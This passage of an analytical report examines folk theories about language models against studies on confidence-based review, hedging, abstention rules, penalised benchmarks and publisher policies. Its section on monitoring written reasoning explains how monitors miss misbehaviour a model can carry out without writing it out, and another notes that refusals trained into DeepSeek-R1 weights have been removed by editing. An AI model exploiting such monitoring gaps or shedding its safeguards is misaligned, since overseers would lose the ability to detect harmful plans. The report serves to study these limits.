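The explanation was also a good one. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a single answer, for the mathematical reasons that Ma and colleagues set out, and janus knew of models trained with RLHF that behaved this way. But supervised fine-tuning on only the top-rated outputs can also narrow the range of answers, since the model isn't trained on the others. Watching text-davinci-002 more closely would not have shown which method was responsible, so someone had to check how OpenAI had trained it.

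### The same problem in software engineering

Programmers held confident beliefs about their work long before language models, and researchers have checked some of them against records. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021) tested five influential beliefs dating from between 1967 and 1993 on data from 1,356 developers.

| Belief | Clear support in the data? |
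|---|---|
| Productivity and reliability depend on a program's length, whatever the language | No |
| Object-oriented programming reduces errors and encourages reuse | No |
| Quality entails productivity | Yes |
| Individual developers' performance varies considerably | No |
| It takes 5,000 hours to turn a novice into an expert | No |

The records came from a training course that ran in many countries between 1995 and 2006. Most of the developers worked in industry, and they all wrote the same ten small programs, typically 100 to 200 lines long. Using the same programs makes comparison easy, but a belief that fails on exercises that take an afternoon could still hold in a project that lasts years. The course also taught that a disciplined process improves both quality and productivity, which is close to the one belief the data supported.

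Other checks have had similar results. Shrikanth and colleagues cite a search for evidence that a bug becomes exponentially more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program. The search found only ten papers that had tested the claim, of which five supported it and five did not. They also cite a 2016 study at Microsoft, in which developers' beliefs differed widely from one another and from the evidence.

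Four of the five beliefs had scattered support, for instance in some programming languages but not others. Shrikanth and colleagues suggest that such beliefs last because of this partial support. A developer who has worked in one language for years may have seen a real effect many times without ever finding out that it disappears in another.

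## Which safety practices rest on these beliefs?

Developers and institutions have built safety practices on folk theories about language models. Each practice needs its own test, because one based on a false theory may still work for another reason, and one based on a sound theory can fail.

### Sending unsure answers to a reviewer

A common safeguard is to send an answer to a human reviewer when the model's stated confidence is low. This assumes that stated confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers have time to check the 200 with the lowest stated confidence. The first row of the table uses invented numbers, and the second shows the results expected by chance.

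| Stated confidence | Wrong answers reviewed | Right answers reviewed | Wrong answers that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 70 | 130 | 30 |
| Uninformative | 20 | 180 | 80 |

If a model's confidence doesn't help predict which answers are wrong, the reviewers do no better than if they picked 200 answers at random, and 10% of the answers they don't see are wrong. If confidence does help, that figure falls to 3.8%. Three models were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones when matching exam answers to their writers. In cases like that, reviewers would see fewer than the 20 errors expected in a random pick.

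Hedging is a weak basis for choosing which answers to review. In a set of 1,000 answers with 100 errors, at the hedging rates Sadi and colleagues found in five open models, reviewing every hedged answer would mean checking about 125 answers and would catch 25 errors. Reviewing the same number chosen at random would catch 12 or 13.

Calibration also matters if the rule sends answers to review only when confidence falls below a fixed cutoff, such as 80%. If a model reports 90% or 95% confidence for nearly every answer, almost nothing will be reviewed, even if its 90% answers are wrong more often than its 95% answers. Reviewing a fixed share of answers, starting with the least confident, avoids this problem.

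Researchers have tested this kind of review on benchmarks, though often with signals other than stated confidence. *Pinocchio* (2026) uses a separate calibrator to score answers, and reviewing the lowest-scoring half caught 83% of errors, versus 50% expected by chance. *VERDI* (2026) reads confidence from the reasoning of GPT-5.4-mini as it judges other models' outputs. It flagged 17% to 23% of the judgments and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. These figures are for the best cutoff, so one chosen in advance might do worse.

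A system can catch a higher share of errors just by sending more cases to review. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Claude Opus alone sent 49% of cases to review and caught about 68% of the errors. A combined signal caught 87% but sent 79% of cases to review. It beat random selection by only about 8 percentage points, compared with 19 for Opus alone.

A model's internal activity may help detect errors when its output gives little warning of them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on financial questions, with only enough reviewers to check 10% to 30% of the answers. In models that tended to commit firmly to wrong answers, a probe of internal activity caught more errors than any signal taken from the output. The probe did no better than output signals in Llama 3.1 8B, whose output was already informative. Customers of commercial models usually can't use probes because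 they don't have access to the models' internal activity.

Review also depends on people recognising the errors they see. If reviewers spot three quarters of them, they catch about 52 of the 70 errors in the first row. *Pinocchio* assumes a rate of 75% for a junior analyst but does not measure it.

Lin describes two medical trials in which how people worked with a model made a large difference. In the first, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher. In the second, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. These doctors were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources.

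### Leaving the decision to the reader

Many chatbots have no reviewers, so users must decide which answers to check. Hedges can help only if users respond to them and the model hedges where it is more likely to be wrong.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested the first condition in experiments described by UC Irvine (2025). They recruited 301 people in the United States, showed them a model's answers to sets of 40 questions from MMLU, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When participants read the model's ordinary explanations, they consistently overestimated its accuracy.

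The researchers then changed the prompts so that the model's wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched its internal confidence. Participants put less trust in answers that expressed more doubt, and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Readers do respond to hedges, but the researchers made the wording match the model's confidence, and models often don't do this on their own. If the hedges were in the wrong places, readers would probably doubt the wrong answers. Developers who add hedges should also watch the length of answers, since a long explanation could offset the warning.

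The output of an automated system may have no human reader. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that, in a chain of AI agents, confidence determines whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. An overconfident mistake passes straight to the next step. They also cite a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. This could weaken safeguards in which a model checks its own work.

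### Telling a model to admit uncertainty

Developers often add an instruction such as "say so if you are unsure". This assumes that the model has a usable sense of its uncertainty and will express it when asked. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on 16 models, using 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets.

They measured whether an answer's wording matched the model's sampled confidence. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, split each answer into separate claims and scored how decisive each one sounded, from 0 to 1. It also checked how well 20 further answers to the same question supported each claim, which gave the confidence. The score for an answer is

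1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

A claim with a decisiveness of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.6. The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounds completely certain gets about 0.5.

The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without special instructions, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of four simple instructions for each dataset. No single wording was best for all the models.

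MetaFaith uses GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a more elaborate instruction. The most successful kind describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging. It raised average scores by up to 0.24 over a simple instruction, with little loss of accuracy, and people preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to "metacognition" (reflection on one's own thinking). To test this, they removed the description of self-awareness and kept the examples of hedging. The table gives scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions, when the instructions were written by GPT-4o.

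| Model | Simple instruction | Hedging examples only | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The hedging examples alone produced 46% of the gain for Gemini and 84% for Llama. The description of self-awareness increased the gain in every model, but Liu and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, so the extra gain is not evidence that the models reflected on their own thinking.

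A good score also doesn't mean that the model hedges when it is wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20, it scores well on this measure by sounding certain. Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate links between their scores and ordinary calibration.

We found no test of MetaFaith on models released in 2026. A related experiment suggests that a prompt can change the confidence a model states without changing how it acts. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models stated their confidence and could abstain to avoid a penalty for wrong answers. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain barely changed their behaviour, and they kept answering as the penalty rose.

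### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

A more precise instruction states the scoring rule, as Kalai and colleagues did in their SimpleQA experiment. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above t. The math is correct, but the practice also requires the model to estimate that chance and compare it with t.

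Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 checkpoints from four series of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt stated only the rule, and another added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
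|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

With the rule alone, the models abstained slightly less when it became stricter, and at the 75% threshold all 12 scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. In a separate test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, and the threshold still hardly affected whether they answered, so lacking that information was not the only problem.

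The extra line worked better, even though the models were not applying the threshold. With the threshold at 75%, they answered only 9% of the questions but got 84% of those right, which scored slightly better than abstaining on everything. But they were almost as cautious at 50%, where they should have answered many more. A developer who saw abstention jump from 20% to 91% could easily conclude that the models were considering how likely they were to be right.

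These models are small. The commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stated penalty, but too weakly. A model can also abstain too much. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

Developers can measure the threshold a model actually uses instead of assuming it follows the stated one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this by fitting a curve that relates abstention to confidence and finding the point where the model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

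Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the probability of "yes" into an estimated chance of being right, and withheld answers below the threshold. A 50% threshold let through 46% of the answers, 71% of which were right, and scored higher than the extra line in all 12 checkpoints.

However, the conversion relied on questions with known answers. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the result at 75% was worse than abstaining on every question. A cutoff for human review could fail in the same way when users start asking a different kind of question.

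Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds. At 75%, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered to at least 93%. Training for a single fixed penalty may work better, according to research that Moon cites. However, a penalty used as a reward can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer.

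### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Adding penalties to benchmarks rests on the belief that developers use the scores to guide their work. If they don't, the penalties will reorder the rankings without changing the models.

Soon after the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) adopted the idea in its benchmark AA-Omniscience. The benchmark, launched in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention scores 0. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), cites Kalai and colleagues for the point that many evaluations reward guessing.

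The scores have risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis reports that at launch the best score was 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 33. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version on which most models score lower because it omits questions that had become too easy.

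A model's score can rise because it answers more questions correctly or because it more often declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. We can use these figures to estimate how two of the leading models got their scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
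|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the higher net score because it makes far fewer errors.

Developers have also begun to report such scores. Anthropic's main measure of factual accuracy for Claude Mythos Preview was the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. On a set of hard questions, the model got 60.1% right, was unsure on 12.9% and got the other 27% wrong, for a net score of about 33.

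Reporting a net score doesn't guarantee that a model will guess less. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more wrong answers. Its accuracy is higher, but its net score is slightly lower.

Google has taken a milder approach. It reports accuracy on attempted questions alongside overall accuracy, but does not penalise errors. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 declined 13% of questions and got 55.7% of all questions right, or 64.3% of those it attempted. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions it had to answer from memory. Attempted accuracy is also flawed, because a model could score 100% by answering only one very easy question.

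Net scores have improved since 2025, and at least two leading models now make few errors on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But models also became more knowledgeable over the same period, and no study has tested whether penalties changed what developers did.

### Monitoring written reasoning

A developer who monitors a model by reading its reasoning assumes that misbehaviour will leave traces there. If it doesn't, the monitor will miss it. Tests with planted clues support the assumption mainly for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and recent models can do more without writing it out.

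A monitor can therefore become less effective when the model changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose it catches 99% of misbehaviour that requires written work and none of the rest. If 90% of a model's possible misbehaviour requires written work, the monitor catches 89% of the total. If only half of a later model's possible misbehaviour requires it, the same monitor catches just under 50%. A developer who tested only cases with written work would see no decline.

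A developer can claim, on this evidence, that a monitor detects a certain kind of behaviour at a measured rate in a particular model. The claim should come with a test of what that model can do without writing out its reasoning. The evidence does not justify treating harmless-looking reasoning as proof that a model has no harmful plan.

OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests as a whole six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI tells readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

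### Treating post-training as a filter

Some safety arguments treat post-training as a filter that a company can add or remove without affecting the rest of the model. DeepSeek-R1, which Lin uses as a case study, shows why post-training and filters need separate treatment. In the official app, software outside the model monitors conversations and interrupts or overwrites answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The model's weights also produce refusals and official positions. A sensitive question in a longer prompt can make the model stop reasoning step by step, which a separate filter would not do.

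Anyone can download R1's weights, but the outside filter stays on the company's servers. A safety test of the app therefore doesn't cover the downloaded model. The company also trained refusals into the weights themselves, but independent groups have reduced those refusals by retraining or editing the weights, while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

If a company has tested an outside filter, it can reasonably claim that the filter blocks certain outputs. It can also claim that removing the filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. It can claim only those effects of post-training that it has measured by comparing the model before and after, with any outside filters held fixed. Because narrow training can affect unrelated behaviour, those measurements have to include subjects that the training did not cover. Outsiders can't make this comparison for most commercial models,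 since they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter.

### How a folk theory becomes a rule

Academic publishers have written folk theories into their policies on AI. Lin examined the policies of SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science and the American Psychological Association as they stood in April 2026.

| Wording | Folk theory | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
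| APS: text can be "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" | A model is just autocomplete | Whether the system used sources and whether anyone checked the text |
| APS: some models "present an incomplete picture" because their training data ends at a certain date | A model only reflects its training data | Whether the system can search for newer information |
| SAGE: models could "reproduce significant text chunks" | A model just memorises | Uncredited paraphrase, which Lin considers more common |
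| APA: the operator "will likely have access" to what users enter | A model remembers everything | What a particular product stores and who can read it |
| SAGE and APS: models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" | A model understands nothing | How reliable the system is at a particular task |

Several of these statements are fair warnings, because models write plausible falsehoods and many companies keep what users type. The folk theory does harm when a rule depends on it. For example, a ban on entering confidential manuscripts into any AI system would also cover a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer and sends nothing to a company.

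The policies also require authors to disclose AI use and check citations, which is sensible whatever one believes about models. But disclosure rules seem to have had little effect. Lin cites an analysis that found about 70% of journals had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, few authors disclosed it, and journals with and without policies had similar rates. This comparison can't show whether clearer wording would have helped, since authors may have ignored the rules.

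After lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit, cited cases that a chatbot had invented, some judges issued orders about "AI use" in general. Lin argues that such orders miss the specific risk of fabricated sources. Requiring lawyers to look up every case they cite would address that risk without relying on any theory of how a chatbot works.
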